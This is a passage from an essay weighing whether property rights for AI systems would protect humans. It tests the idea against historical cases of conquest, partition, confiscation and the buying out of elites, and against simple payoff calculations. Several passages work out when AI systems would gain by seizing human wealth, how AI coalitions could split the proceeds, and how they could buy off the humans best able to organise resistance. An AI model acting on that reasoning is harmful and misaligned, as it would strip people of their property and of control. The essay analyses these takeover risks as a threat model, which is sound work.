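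Most people were farmers who had to keep supplying tribute and labour. As one commenter on Kokotajlo's talk explained, the Spaniards at first didn't speak the local languages, so they worked through local lords and took over the existing system of tribute and forced labour. The Spaniards made it harsher by sending people to mines and building sites while epidemics were killing those who grew the food.

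Nobody counted the population of central Mexico before the conquest, and estimates for 1519 range from under 5 million to about 25 million. If about 1 million Native people were left at the low point in the early seventeenth century, the population had fallen by nearly 80% on the lowest estimate and by 96% on the highest. Scholars who prefer a low starting figure usually think more people survived. Epidemics caused most of the deaths on any of these estimates, and forced labour and hunger added to them.

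### Less than total expropriation

Assadi uses Mexico as evidence that conquerors seldom take everything. He writes in *The case for AI property rights* that not even the Mongols or the conquistadors seized all the property of the peoples they defeated, and he makes the same point about Indian princes under British rule. On AXRP he said that the Aztec royal family kept its rank because people already accepted it, which made the country easier to govern. He also told a story in which the Mongols planned to kill the Chinese and turn their land into pasture, until an adviser, Yelü Chucai, persuaded them that taxing the Chinese would bring in more.

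Judged by who owned property after the conquest, Mexico was not a case of "total expropriation". Many nobles kept estates, and Native towns kept much of their farmland for decades. Filan objected that conquerors often enslaved people even when they didn't take everything they owned. Assadi answered that this wasn't typical even of the Romans, who surely didn't enslave everyone in Gaul. But conquerors can take a great deal without enslaving people. A farmer with a hut and a small field owns little except his own labour, and the Spaniards took much of that. "Total expropriation" is such a high standard that someone could lose most of what makes life bearable without meeting it.

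Both conquerors showed restraint because the people they conquered were useful to them. The Spaniards needed lords to collect tribute and commoners to grow maize and dig silver. When the population collapsed, Spanish landowners took over much of the empty land. The Mongols spared the Chinese because taxing farmers was worth more than grazing sheep on their land. Yelü Chucai's argument would have failed if pasture had been the more profitable use of the land, as solar panels are in the hectare example. Assadi hopes that property law will protect people even when nobody needs their work, but Mexico offers little evidence for that. He accepts that denying AIs property rights could eventually lead to a war that leaves people in the position of the Cherokee, who got less than they were due but still had something.

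### How three powers shared Poland

The Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth was one of the largest states in Europe, with over 700,000 square kilometres and perhaps 12 to 14 million people, but it was very weak. A single member of its parliament could block any decision, and the neighbouring powers bribed members to do so. Parliament had limited the army to 24,000 men in 1717, while each of the neighbours could field well over 100,000. Russia dominated the country and had helped to put its king on the throne.

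The first partition of Poland grew out of a war between Russia and the Ottoman Empire. Russia won a series of victories after 1768 and seemed likely to gain land along the Danube, which alarmed Austria enough that it considered fighting Russia. Frederick the Great of Prussia, Russia's ally, didn't want to be dragged into such a war and had long wanted a piece of Poland. He proposed that Russia take land from Poland instead, and that Austria and Prussia each take some too.

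Diplomats called this the principle of compensation. If one great power gained territory, the others should gain enough to keep their relative strength the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three powers each have a strength of 100 and that one is about to gain 20. The other two may prefer to fight now rather than face a stronger rival later, which is the commitment problem. Compensation solves this problem by having each of the three take 20 from a fourth country that can't refuse. Each power then has a strength of 120, and none has a new reason to attack the others.

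The three powers signed their agreement in August 1772 and made the Polish parliament approve it. Russia and Prussia took more land in 1793, again forcing parliament to consent, and in 1795 all three powers divided the rest:

| | Russia | Prussia | Austria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1772 | 92,000 km²; 1.3 million people | 36,000 km²; 0.6 million | 83,000 km²; 2.65 million |
| 1793 | 250,000 km²; about 3 million | 58,000 km²; about 1 million | nothing |
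| 1795 | 120,000 km²; 1.2 million | 55,000 km²; 1 million | 47,000 km²; 1.2 million |

The population figures are rough, and by some totals Russia gained only about 1 million people in 1793. Poland lost about 28% of its original territory in the first partition, 42% in the second and the remaining 30% in the third.

The shares differed in size because the powers cared about more than area. In 1772 Prussia took the least land, but that land connected its two main territories and gave it control over most of Poland's foreign trade, which went down the Vistula to the Baltic. Austria received the most people.

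Poland tried to use its neighbours' rivalry. In 1790 it made a defensive alliance with Prussia, and the next year it adopted a constitution that abolished the single-member veto. A group of Polish nobles who opposed the reforms asked Russia for help, and in 1792 Russia invaded. Prussia refused to honour the alliance and took a share of Poland in 1793, partly as compensation for the cost of its war against revolutionary France. The nobles who had called in the Russians wanted their old constitution back, but like the Tlaxcalans they ended up as subjects of their powerful ally. After a Polish uprising in 1794, Russia, Prussia and Austria divided what was left.

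Compensation didn't end the rivalry among them. Prussia and Austria fought a short war over Bavaria in 1778–79, with few battles. But the three never fought one another over the partitions, and this peace was bad for Poland, because sharing it gave them a common interest in keeping it down. Poland became independent again only in 1918, after 123 years, when the three had fought on opposite sides in the First World War and all three monarchies had fallen.

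When Poland lost its state, most Polish landowners at first kept their estates and the serfs who worked them. But their ownership became less secure without a Polish state, and Russia confiscated thousands of estates after the uprisings of 1830 and 1863.

### Africa and the prophet

European governments applied similar methods to Africa. Fourteen governments, nearly all of them European, sent delegates to a conference in Berlin in 1884–85, and no African ruler took part. The governments agreed that any power claiming new land on the African coast should notify the others and maintain some authority there. Europeans controlled perhaps a tenth of the continent in 1880 and about nine-tenths by 1914. Britain and France came close to war in 1898 over Fashoda, a fort on the Nile, but then settled. European agents collected treaties from African rulers, but European governments used these mostly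 as evidence against one another's claims.

Kokotajlo imagines a "Hansonian prophet", named after Robin Hanson, in a Native American tribe. The prophet tells his people that the laws that keep peace among European nations will benefit them too, so they should register as a nation, sign treaties and rely on the same balance of power. Kokotajlo thinks the prophet would have been "disastrously wrong".

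The Cherokee did more or less what the prophet advised. Ethiopia came closest to making it work. It bought modern rifles from European countries that were competing for influence there, and in 1896 used them to defeat an Italian invasion. In 1923 it joined the League of Nations, whose members promised to protect one another. But when Italy invaded again in 1935, European rivalry hurt Ethiopia. Britain and France, also League members, did little to stop the invasion because they wanted Italy on their side against Germany.

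Hanson could fairly reply that his main condition, a single law for the strong and the weak, is missing from the prophet's advice. Europeans applied different rules to peoples they considered uncivilised. But the strong could keep the peace among themselves without extending their law to the weak, and AI systems might be able to do the same. On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that rival AIs might jointly build a successor that represents a combination of their goals. This would be a new form of compensation, and it need not include people.

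In Mexico, Poland and most of Africa, then, a balance among strong powers did not protect weaker ones. Poland also shows that a balance can make things worse for a weaker power, because Austria and Prussia took Polish land partly to keep up with Russia.

### When neighbours want a buffer

The best evidence that rivalry can protect a weaker state comes from Siam, now Thailand, which never became a colony. By the 1890s it lay between British Burma and French Indochina, and either empire could probably have conquered it. But in 1896 Britain and France agreed that neither would send troops into Siam's central river valley without the other's consent, because both preferred a weak state there to a shared border. Siam's king, Chulalongkorn, also modernised the government and hired advisers from several countries to avoid depending on any one of them.

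Siam gave up land and some of its sovereignty to survive. France took the Lao lands east of the Mekong in 1893 after sending gunboats to Bangkok, and further territory in 1904 and 1907. Britain took four Malay states in 1909. Foreigners had their own courts in Siam, and treaties limited its import duties until well into the twentieth century. Still, Siam's people kept their own government and most of their property, a much better outcome than Poland's.

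A simple calculation suggests why the two cases differ. Suppose two empires could split a country, and each half is worth 10. If conquest costs each empire 4 and guarding their new common border costs each 8, both would lose 2, so they leave the country alone. If the country is so weak that conquest costs only 1, and guarding the border costs only 3, each gains 6. A buffer is therefore safest when it can resist somewhat and its neighbours strongly fear each other. Poland had also separated rival powers before 1772, but it could hardly defend itself, and its neighbours had found a way to expand without frightening one another.

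Belgium did even better than Siam for a time. In 1839 the European powers guaranteed its neutrality, and it had 75 years of peace before Germany invaded in 1914. The invasion helped bring Britain into the war, and Belgium regained its independence when the war ended. But Belgium belonged to the same system of treaties as its guarantors, and Britain had a strong interest in keeping a rival off the coast opposite its own.

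People might be useful to rival AI systems in a similar way, as neutral operators of something the systems all depend on, such as a power grid or a property register. If none of the systems controlled the people who ran it, each would have a reason to stop the others from seizing it. That would protect those people for as long as the systems could not agree on a replacement. Where people live would probably not make them useful, because a buffer works by keeping armies apart, and a strip of human territory between data centres would do little to stop attacks through computer networks.

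## Russia, the American South and Uganda: does taking from one group endanger everyone's property?

Assadi hopes that people would be safe among AI systems because the systems would fear for their own property, whereas a buffer state survives because its neighbours fear each other's armies. If he is right, the systems' fear would protect even people who produce nothing and could not win a war.

Assadi's main example in *The case for AI property rights* is Alaska, where all the wealth not owned by the federal government comes to about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could take it, since they have enough votes to amend the Constitution and strip Alaskans of their rights, and they would easily win a civil war. Assadi grants that sympathy for Alaskans is part of what stops them, but he thinks the main reason is that owners in every other state would wonder who was next. Someone who may lose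 his restaurant tomorrow has little reason to clean its floors today, so even owners who were never robbed would suffer, because there would be less worth buying.

In this view, property is a focal point, like a shoreline that enemies at war both respect. It doesn't depend on affection, shared values or equal strength. A man who sells ice cream on a beach couldn't understand Amazon's contracts and software, and Amazon doesn't need him, but his cart is safe. Assadi thinks AI systems may likewise cooperate in ways we can't understand, while people keep the simpler rights they do understand.

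AI systems could switch to another rule about who can own property, and Assadi accepts that his argument fails if they would gain more than they lose by switching. They might recognise property only for a single supreme AI, only for those with superhuman skill at coordination, or only for AIs. He thinks a single supreme AI is unlikely to emerge, and that AI systems will differ too much in skill to form one class of coordinators. A rule that only AIs can own property is harder to dismiss, because people and machines are so easy to tell apart.

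Assadi expects AI systems to reason "first they came for the humans", after the lines by Martin Niemöller. Niemöller, a German pastor, at first supported Hitler but turned against the regime when it began to persecute Christians of Jewish ancestry, including members of his own congregation. The example fits Assadi's argument poorly, because although the Nazis robbed Jewish owners of nearly everything, most other Germans who stayed silent kept their shops and houses until the war reached them.

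### Fear of becoming obsolete

On AXRP, Assadi gave a reason why even a very powerful AI system should worry that it might be the next to lose its property. He imagined weak, middling and strong AI systems, called A, B and C. All three do useful work, while people do none. If the AI systems rob people, the A systems learn that owners lose their property once they stop being useful. Newer models will one day make the A systems useless too, and by then the A systems will have savings to lose. Later the same will happen to B, and then to C. Each grade therefore has a reason to defend the useless owners below it, much as workers who expect to retire have a reason to defend pensions.

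The argument works only if progress continues, or at least if nobody knows when it will end. Suppose everyone knows that C is the last and best model there will ever be. C will never need protection, so it can rob B as soon as B is useless. B expects this and so gains nothing by sparing A, and A in turn gains nothing by sparing people. Assadi suggested that changing tastes could make any AI system obsolete even after scientific progress ends, as one children's craze replaces another, but he called this very speculative.

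Assadi also argued that even if the strongest systems knew they were safe, robbing people might lead weaker AI systems to strike or demand higher pay. Filan replied that the strong systems could then destroy the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, which no human conqueror can do. Assadi thought the weaker systems could wreck those computers first. He also thought that small, cheap systems might always be better suited to simple jobs, in which case the strong systems would have to replace the ones they destroyed.

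Filan also doubted that precedents work this way, since people kill pigs without worrying that AI systems will one day follow their example. Assadi answered that most people have never thought about it, whereas AI systems will know from the start that stronger ones are coming. But that knowledge gives B a reason to spare people only if C will treat B better as a result, and a C system that wants B's property may take it whatever B did.

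### When taking pays

A short calculation shows how much fear it would take to protect people. Suppose people own a share *h* of all wealth and AI systems own the rest, 1 − *h*. If the AI systems take people's share, they own everything. But the taking also creates a chance *q* that the property system collapses and the takers lose everything, so on average they end up with 1 − *q*. Taking beats leaving people alone if

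1 − *q* > 1 − *h*, which means *q* < *h*

Taking people's wealth pays only if the chance of ruin is lower than the share of all wealth that people own. The chance must be below 50% if they own half of all wealth, and below 5% if they own 5%. The same limit applies to the size of the contraction if taking is certain to shrink the economy. If people owned 5%, a 6% contraction would cost the takers more than they could gain.

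By this calculation people are safer when they own a small share, and Assadi expects AI systems to control most property eventually whatever we do. However, *q* may fall along with *h*. Robbing the owners of half the economy would alarm everyone, but hardly anyone might be alarmed if the victims were a small and unusual group. If people own 5% and the chance of ruin is only 2%, AI systems can expect to gain by taking people's property.

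The calculation also treats the takers as one party. Suppose that 100 AI systems own 0.95% each, and one of them takes the entire 5% that people own. Its wealth rises from 0.95% to 5.95%, so on average it gains even if it has an 80% chance of losing everything. The other 99 share the danger and gain nothing. They have good reason to stop the thief, but the United States also had good reasons to keep squatters off Cherokee land and did not.

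### Soviet Russia, 1918 to 1921

Assadi cites the Bolsheviks' economic policy during the Russian Civil War, later called War Communism, as evidence that abolishing property ruins an economy. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) describes how the seizures spread. The Bolsheviks began in late 1917 with aristocratic estates and the Church's land and treasures, though peasant communities took much of the land. In January 1918 the government nationalised the banks, and in June it took over large-scale industry. That summer it began to requisition grain, and the next year it gave each region a compulsory quota. By November 1920 public ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

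Peasants who had gained from the landlords' ruin began to lose their own grain within a year. The Bolsheviks had never promised to stop at the landlords. They opposed private ownership on principle, and they needed to feed the cities and the army. So although this resembles the sequence Assadi warns about, Russia shows what happens when a government attacks property in general, not when it robs one group and leaves the rest alone.

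The same two economic historians had already worked out Russia's national income for these years. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, give figures that broadly support the ones Assadi quoted from memory:

| | Assadi | Markevich and Harrison |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | output down 80% | large-scale industry down 84% from 1913 to 1921; all industry down about three-quarters |
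| Farming | grain harvest down 40% | all farm output down 55% from 1913 to 1921 |
| Urban wages | down about two-thirds | money wages down 96% in real terms, though workers also lived on stocks and barter |

Assadi was also right that the combined population of Moscow and Petrograd (now St Petersburg) fell by almost 60%. Petrograd's population fell from roughly 2.4 million in early 1917 to just over 700,000 in 1920, and Moscow's fell from about 2 million to about 1 million.

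Confiscation did not cause all of this. Within the later Soviet borders, national income had fallen to 82% of its 1913 level by 1917, before the Bolsheviks could have had much effect. It then dropped to 50% in 1918, 43% in 1919 and 38% in 1921. The First World War therefore accounts for 18 of the 62 percentage points lost by 1921, and the Bolsheviks' policies, the civil war and the weather together account for the other 44.

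Markevich and Harrison think the policies did more damage than the fighting. The steepest economic decline came in 1918, before the heaviest battles between the Red and White armies, and half of the total decline in large-scale industry came that year. Between 1917 and 1919, peasants reduced the area they sowed by 12% even in provinces without fighting, compared with a fifth in provinces where there was fighting.

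This evidence is good but not conclusive. The big factories had depended on army orders, which would have shrunk after the peace with Germany in March 1918 no matter who owned the factories. Peaceful provinces also lost men to the armies and lost trade with the regions at war. Harrison and Markevich write that there is still no definitive study of the subject.

The recovery is harder for Assadi to explain. In March 1921, with famine beginning and revolts breaking out, the government stopped requisitioning grain and let peasants sell their surplus. It also allowed small private firms again. After the drought and famine of 1921, output grew quickly, and by 1926–27 national income was back above its 1913 level, although income per person was not. The Bolsheviks had restored enough confidence among the people whose work they needed without giving anything back to the landlords and factory owners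 they had robbed. AI systems might likewise be able to restore confidence among themselves after robbing people, without compensating them.

The peasants' new security didn't last, however. From 1929 Stalin's government took their land and animals too, so anyone who had seen the landlords' fate as a warning was right in the end. About 13 million people died prematurely between 1914 and 1923, only one in eight of them on the battlefields of the First World War, but the Bolshevik party, which had ordered the confiscations, stayed in power for seventy years.

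### American slavery

In the United States, enslaved people had almost no rights for generations, while the property of most free people stayed secure. The 1860 census counted 3.95 million enslaved people, about one in eight of the population. Estimates of their market value are usually between $3 billion and $3.5 billion. That was about a fifth of all the wealth the census recorded, and more than the value of the country's factories and railways combined.

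Slaveholders took everything enslaved people produced beyond their keep, and could sell them away from their families. White Americans still bought land, signed contracts and lent money with a good deal of confidence, apart from Loyalists, whose estates the revolutionaries confiscated. Banks accepted enslaved people as security for loans just as they accepted land. By Assadi's reasoning, slavery should have frightened other owners, because if a court would let one person own another, no poor white farmer could be sure of his farm.

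White farmers in the American South did not fear that their own property would be taken next, because they knew that even if they became poor, old or useless, they would not become Black. In Assadi's ladder, the line runs between the useful and the useless, and every AI system may eventually become useless. If the line ran between machines and people instead, no AI system would have to worry about ending up on the wrong side.

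Slavery did endanger free people who resembled its victims. About 488,000 Black Americans were free in 1860, and some owned farms and businesses. But kidnappers sold free Black people into slavery, and in 1859 Arkansas ordered nearly all its free Black residents to leave the state or be enslaved. Similarly, AI systems that robbed humans might go on to threaten digital copies of human minds, or AI systems closely tied to human owners, without threatening AI systems in general.

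Strong property rights helped sustain slavery. In Dred Scott (1857), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not ban slavery from the western territories, partly because a ban would take slaveholders' property without due process of law. It also held that Black Americans could not be citizens. A society of AI systems that cared a great deal about property might similarly protect assets taken from people, once AI systems had bought, sold and borrowed against those assets.

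Slavery ended in disaster for the last generation of slaveholders. In the Civil War of 1861–65, Confederate output fell by half and real wages sank to 11% of their pre-war level, according to figures that Markevich and Harrison cite for comparison with Russia. Emancipation then wiped out the $3 billion or more that slaveholders held in enslaved people, nearly all of it without compensation. But Virginia had written hereditary slavery into law in 1662, two centuries earlier, and most slaveholders died long before the war. One ruin in two hundred years is a risk of about 0.5% a year, while economic historians often estimate that slaveholders earned 5–10% a year on what they paid for people.

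In 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in which enslaved rebels killed more than fifty white people. The state legislature then debated whether to end slavery. Assadi recounted on AXRP that somebody compared slavery to tiger farms, which may be profitable for the farmer but are dangerous for everyone nearby. The legislature kept slavery and tightened the laws on Black people. Even then, white Virginians feared the people they had enslaved, not that their neighbours would learn from slavery to rob them.

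Assadi could answer that the enslaved had never been members of the American property system. Slave traders brought them, or their ancestors, from outside it, and the law gave them no place in it. He wants AI systems to join a system in which people already own things, so that robbing people would mean expelling members.

### Uganda, 1972

Uganda's Asians were members of that kind. Most came from families that had left British India, and many of these families had been in Uganda for two or three generations. Asians numbered about 74,000 in 1969, less than 1% of the population, but owned most of the larger shops, factories and sugar estates. They held this property under the same laws as everyone else, although some were Ugandan citizens and many had British passports.

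In August 1972 Idi Amin, a general who had seized power the year before, gave Asians with foreign passports 90 days to leave Uganda. Officials also refused to recognise the Ugandan citizenship of many Asians who claimed it. At least 50,000 Asians left, and they could take very little with them.

The government reallocated 5,655 firms, farms and ranches, by a count that historians often cite. It gave 5,443 of them (96%) to individuals, many of whom were soldiers and other allies of the regime. Some of the largest businesses went to a state corporation. Many of the new owners sold their stock and couldn't replace it, because they had no experience of the trade and no credit with suppliers.

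By one set of figures, Uganda's manufacturing output fell by about two-thirds, from 740 million shillings in 1972 to 254 million in 1979. Sugar production fell from well over 100,000 tonnes a year to a few thousand by 1980. The expulsion was surely a major cause of the economic decline, but Uganda also suffered from higher oil prices, the break-up of a customs union with its neighbours and, in 1978–79, a war with Tanzania.

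Other owners also became less secure, as Assadi would predict. Within months Amin began to take over British companies and tea estates. In 1975 he declared all land public, turned freeholds into leases, and set up military tribunals for economic crimes such as hoarding and overcharging. African Ugandans with good cars or profitable shops had reason to fear soldiers who wanted them. But the expulsion may not have caused all this. Amin's men had been killing soldiers from rival ethnic groups since 1971, so the lawlessness that reached other owners predated the expulsion.

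The expulsion hurt Uganda as a whole, but a soldier who had owned nothing and received a shop was better off, even if the shop was empty a year later. He had hardly any property to worry about losing. Similarly, the AI system most likely to start robbing people may be one that owns very little, which is part of Assadi's reason for giving AI systems property.

Uganda also lost more than AI systems would risk losing. When the Asians left, the country lost their skills and business contacts, as Russia had lost those of the factory owners and managers who fled after 1917. People in Assadi's scenario do no useful work, so robbing them would remove no skills. Production would suffer only if the AI systems became afraid of each other.

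From the 1980s, Ugandan governments invited Asian owners to reclaim their property, and they eventually returned several thousand buildings and businesses. Some of the old families rebuilt their sugar companies. The governments returned the property largely because they wanted investment. The exiles therefore had leverage that owners who only collect income from property would lack in a society of AI systems.

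White owners in the American South elected the legislatures, sat on the juries and served in the militias, so they could rob one group without giving anyone the power to rob them. Ugandan owners had no such control over Amin, who answered to no court and could do to others anything he could do to Asians. So AI systems with good laws and a secure peace among themselves might find it safer to rob people than AI systems under a single tyrant would.

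### A city ruled by mice

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to have no trouble robbing people without robbing each other. If Anyone Builds It describes two AI systems agreeing to leave each other's things alone unless both gain from a trade. The agreement doesn't require them to treat most of the Earth's resources as belonging to humans. If we see a farmer take eggs from a hen, we don't conclude that he will rob his neighbours. Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI system that took our property would look no more like a thief to other AI systems, and that those systems might also be able to inspect its mind to check that it was honest with them.

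Yudkowsky and Soares compare a world in which people still own nearly everything to a city ruled by mice. The mice make decisions by running across a board with the options written on it. They own most of the city's property, and the law requires the human residents to use it for the mice's benefit. Yudkowsky and Soares are confident that the humans would end up with almost all the power, because the law gives control to creatures that can't exercise it, though nobody can predict when the revolution would come or what government would follow.

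The comparison with mice is convincing about government, since mice can't tell whether anyone has carried out their decisions. It is less convincing about ownership. A two-year-old who inherits a fortune is usually still rich when she grows up, even though she can't read the accounts and her trustees could easily cheat her, because a court would punish them if they did. But judges were once children and mostly care about them, and they have no such ties to mice. It is hard to say whether AI judges would regard people more as human judges regard children or as they regard mice.

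The mice also own most of the city, which is the most dangerous position in the calculation above. If people own 95% of all wealth, AI systems would gain by taking it unless the chance of ruin is at least 95%. In Assadi's account, people would own only a small share by the time they were helpless. Part of the disagreement is therefore about whether people could safely go from owning nearly everything to owning a little when AI systems were already strong enough to take it all.

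### Where the coalitions would form

Assadi responds to the idea of property rights for AIs only by arguing that nobody knows in advance who will side with whom. Most ways of dividing the world in two, even natural ones, have never led to a war. In the First World War, Germany allied with the Ottoman Empire against Britain, even though the British, like the Germans, were Christian, industrialised Europeans. Future alliances might pit one mixture of people and AI systems against another or, if people no longer mattered, some AI systems against others.

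This uncertainty could make the first robbery dangerous for the robbers. Suppose five AI systems each own 19% of all wealth and people own the other 5%. If the five rob people and share the proceeds equally, each has 20%. But they have shown that a strong enough coalition may take what it likes, so any three of them could join forces to rob the other two. If the fight destroys a quarter of all wealth, the three winners have 25% each and the losers have nothing. A system that doesn't know which side it will be on can expect 15% on average. Since it started with 19%, it gains on average from robbing people only if the chance of such a fight is below 20%.

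In the simple formula, a 5% chance of ruin was enough to protect people who owned 5% of the property. Here it takes a 20% chance of a fight, because most of what one AI system loses goes to another, so on average they lose only what the fight destroys. A smaller chance would deter an AI system that is especially averse to losing everything.

People would also be safer if their property were thoroughly mixed with that of AI systems. Suppose one AI system runs a bank with 30% of its money in loans to people, and another rents its data centre from a pension fund. If AI systems cancelled all human claims, the bank would lose its loans, while the second system might get its data centre for nothing. The bank would have a reason to side with people, and so might anyone who had lent it money. The AI systems taking the property would also have to settle awkward cases, such as a company whose shareholders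 are half human, or an AI system that works for a human family and wants to keep doing so.

American slavery suggests that people who are hard to classify may not be much of an obstacle to taking from one group. Many Americans had both African and European ancestors, and a 1662 Virginia law dealt with this by giving children the status of their mothers. Courts still had to decide disputed cases, but the system lasted for two centuries because powerful people gained from it.

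The uncertainty may also fade. AI systems that had just met might hesitate to break a rule that protected them all, but after years of trading, sharing information and voting together, they might know well which of them could be trusted not to turn on the others. Any group confident of staying together could then rob people at much less risk to its own members.

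## Samurai, Indian princes and British landowners: wealth after usefulness ends

AI systems that wanted people's property might be able to take it legally. Governments can tax, print money and amend constitutions, and whoever controls a government can use these powers against a group that has become useless to it. Japan's samurai, India's princes and Britain's great landowners had large incomes left over from a time when they fought, ruled or ran the countryside. They lost much of that income under governments that kept protecting property in general. Apart from a revolt in Japan, this involved very little violence.

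### The samurai's stipends

The samurai were Japan's hereditary warriors, about 5% of the population. Their lords paid them yearly stipends in rice, and kept paying through more than two centuries of peace. In 1868 a group of mostly lower-ranking samurai overthrew the shogun, Japan's military ruler, and formed a new government in the emperor's name. The new government abolished the lords' domains in 1871, and the stipends then fell entirely on the national treasury, as the National Archives of Japan's *Sample of Government Certificate for the Stipend(100Yen)* explains. In 1873 the government introduced conscription, so it no longer needed samurai even as soldiers.

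The samurai stipends were hard for a government short of money to ignore. *The Samurai Bond* (Basco and Tang, 2023) puts them at a quarter to a third of government spending in the 1870s. Samurai Archives, an online reference work, gives as much as half of state revenue around 1873.

It weakened the samurai's claim in steps. Sakeda and Akita, in *The Samurai Disestablished*, describe how it cut stipends in the domains it had defeated almost to subsistence level before 1869. In 1873 it began to tax stipends, and that December it offered to buy out the smaller ones for six years' income, half in cash and half in bonds. It extended the offer to all samurai in 1874, and about a third of those eligible accepted. In 1876 it made the exchange compulsory and paid only in bonds. The terms for hereditary stipends depended on their size:

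| Yearly stipend | Value of bonds | Interest rate | Yearly interest, as a share of the old stipend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 yen | 14 years' stipend | 7% | 98% |
| 120 yen | 11 years' stipend | 6% | 66% |
| 1,500 yen | 7.5 years' stipend | 5% | 37.5% |
| 80,000 yen | 5 years' stipend | 5% | 25% |

The compulsory exchange created bonds worth 173.9 million yen, more than three times all the public bonds Japan had issued until then. According to Basco and Tang, the government's yearly cost fell from 34.6 million yen before 1868 to 12.8 million after the exchange.

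Samurai revolts broke out in several places in 1876. In early 1877 Saigō Takamori, one of the leaders of the 1868 revolution, led tens of thousands of samurai against the government he had helped create. The government's conscript army, which included many farmers' sons, defeated them by September.

The revolt then hurt the samurai who had stayed at home. Shindo (1954), in *The Inflation in the Early Meiji Era*, calculates that the government paid for the war with about 50 million yen of new paper money, in an economy that needed about 150 million. It borrowed 15 million of this from a bank that high nobles had founded with their own compensation bonds, so the richest of those who had lost from the exchange helped pay to defeat the others. By 1881 the price of rice had doubled and Tokyo prices overall had risen 36%, while the interest on the samurai's bonds stayed the same.

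A family that had once received 20 yen a year now got 19.6 yen in interest. In 1877 that bought 3.8 koku of rice (a koku is roughly what one person ate in a year), but in 1881 it bought only 1.9. A new finance minister then withdrew paper money, and by 1884 rice was almost as cheap as in 1877. Families who had kept their bonds therefore recovered nearly everything they had lost to inflation, but those who had sold bonds to buy food did not. The government eventually repaid every bond, the last in 1906.

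Some samurai did well. National banks could use the bonds as capital, and the number of these banks rose from 6 in 1876 to 153 three years later. Samurai and nobles supplied 76% of the capital. But only 27% of the bonds, by value, went into these banks, and much of that belonged to a few rich nobles in Tokyo. An inspector who visited Ishikawa prefecture in 1882 reported that most former samurai there did no work and increasingly faced hunger and cold, although the government had lent them money to start businesses.

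Most samurai did not rebel, perhaps partly because the government divided them. *Making reform and stability compatible with each other* describes a policy of *elite redeployment*, in which the government gave posts to former elites with financial or administrative skills, who could otherwise have led the opposition. In a time of great uncertainty, people accepted losses as long as their group was treated better than others. AI systems that wanted to reduce human claims could divide people in the same way, by offering good terms to those most able to organise resistance.

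Some samurai also stopped believing they were entitled to their stipends. Abei Iwane, a former official from a defeated domain who later became vice-president of the lower house of parliament, fought his prefecture's governor for the right to give up his stipend. He argued that anyone who lives on unearned income deprives others of their labour, and that stipends kept samurai from learning to earn a living. Sakeda and Akita think the officials who obstructed him probably meant well. They report that only 10–20% of the samurai in his area were willing to give up their stipends.

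Other owners don't seem to have taken the exchange as a warning. The same government was giving farmers title deeds to their land in the 1870s, and investment in banks and companies grew. This is more evidence against Assadi's expectation that taking from one group frightens everyone else. Perhaps merchants and farmers saw the stipends more as a burden on taxpayers than as property like their own.

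### The princes' payments

When British rule in India ended in 1947, more than 550 princes ruled about two-fifths of the subcontinent. They could have caused the new Indian government serious trouble by refusing to join India. Over the next few years, nearly all those within India's borders gave up their states, and in return the government promised most of the important princes a yearly payment called a privy purse.

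The 1950 constitution gave these promises about as much legal protection as a government can offer. Article 291 guaranteed the payments, exempted them from income tax and charged them to the government's main fund, so Parliament didn't have to vote on them each year. Article 362 required governments to respect the princes' personal privileges.

The payments cost the state little. They began at about 58 million rupees a year in total and had fallen to about 48 million by 1970, when nearly 280 princes received them. The total was about a tenth of 1% of central government spending, or 9 paise (hundredths of a rupee) for each Indian. The ruler of Mysore got 2.6 million rupees a year and the ruler of tiny Katodia got 192. Prices had also roughly doubled since 1950, so the real value of the payments had fallen by more than half.

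Indira Gandhi's government tried to abolish the payments in September 1970. Its constitutional amendment passed the lower house but failed in the upper house, where the vote of 149 to 75 was a fraction of a vote short of the required two-thirds. The next day the president of India signed an order withdrawing recognition from every prince, which would have ended the payments without an amendment. The Supreme Court struck the order down in December.

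Gandhi called an early election and won a large majority in March 1971. That November an amendment confirmed Parliament's power to change any part of the constitution. In December the Twenty-sixth Amendment repealed Articles 291 and 362 and ended the payments. Its official statement of reasons described the princes' privileges as "unrelated to any current functions and social purposes". The Supreme Court upheld the amendment in 1993.

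This is a clear example of a commitment problem. The princes had territory to offer in 1947 but none by 1971, so the government no longer gained anything by paying them. The two-thirds rule and the court delayed the end of the payments by fifteen months.

The princes' case also casts doubt on the hope that people could live safely on a tiny share of a very rich economy, because so small a claim would cost little to honour. The princes' claim on the treasury was small too, and abolishing it was popular. Their private property lasted better than the promised payments. They kept their palaces, jewels and investments, although wealth taxes and limits on landholding reduced many of these fortunes. Several turned palaces into hotels, and others won seats in Parliament.

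### British landowners

British landowners held ordinary property from the start, and for a long time they also controlled the government. A survey in the 1870s found that fewer than 7,000 people owned about four-fifths of the land in the United Kingdom. Landowners and their relatives held nearly all the seats in the House of Lords and, until the 1880s, most of those in the House of Commons.

British landowners' share of the country's wealth began to fall long before anyone taxed them heavily. By Thomas Piketty's estimates, farmland made up more than a third of British wealth around 1800 and less than a tenth by 1910. For most of that time landowners grew richer, but the value of factories, railways, city buildings and foreign investments grew much faster. Then, from the late 1870s, steamships and railways brought cheap grain from the American prairies. The price of wheat fell by more than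 half in twenty years, and English farm rents fell by about a quarter, with much larger drops in the grain-growing east.

Landowners had meanwhile lost their hold on Parliament. The electoral reforms of 1884–85 gave many farm labourers the vote. In 1894 the government introduced a new estate duty, payable at death, with a top rate of 8%. In 1909 the Lords rejected a budget that included land taxes and higher death duties. The government forced it through after an election and, in 1911, took away the Lords' power to veto laws. The top rate of estate duty reached 40% in 1919 and 80% in 1949.

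If an owner dies every thirty years, a 40% duty costs a family as much as a yearly tax of about 1.7% of the estate, and an 80% duty as much as a yearly tax of about 5.2%. Farmland often yielded only about 3% a year, so a family that paid the 80% rate in full would lose wealth even if it spent nothing. Many families paid less because they gave property to their heirs well before death, and farmland had lower rates from 1925.

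Landowners sold a lot of land after the First World War, much of it to their tenants. People at the time believed that a quarter of England changed hands within a few years, though later research suggests the share was much smaller. Many families had already invested in other assets, and 167 peers, more than a quarter of the total, were company directors in 1896. Owners of land in growing cities did best. The Grosvenor family, which owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, is still among the richest in the country.

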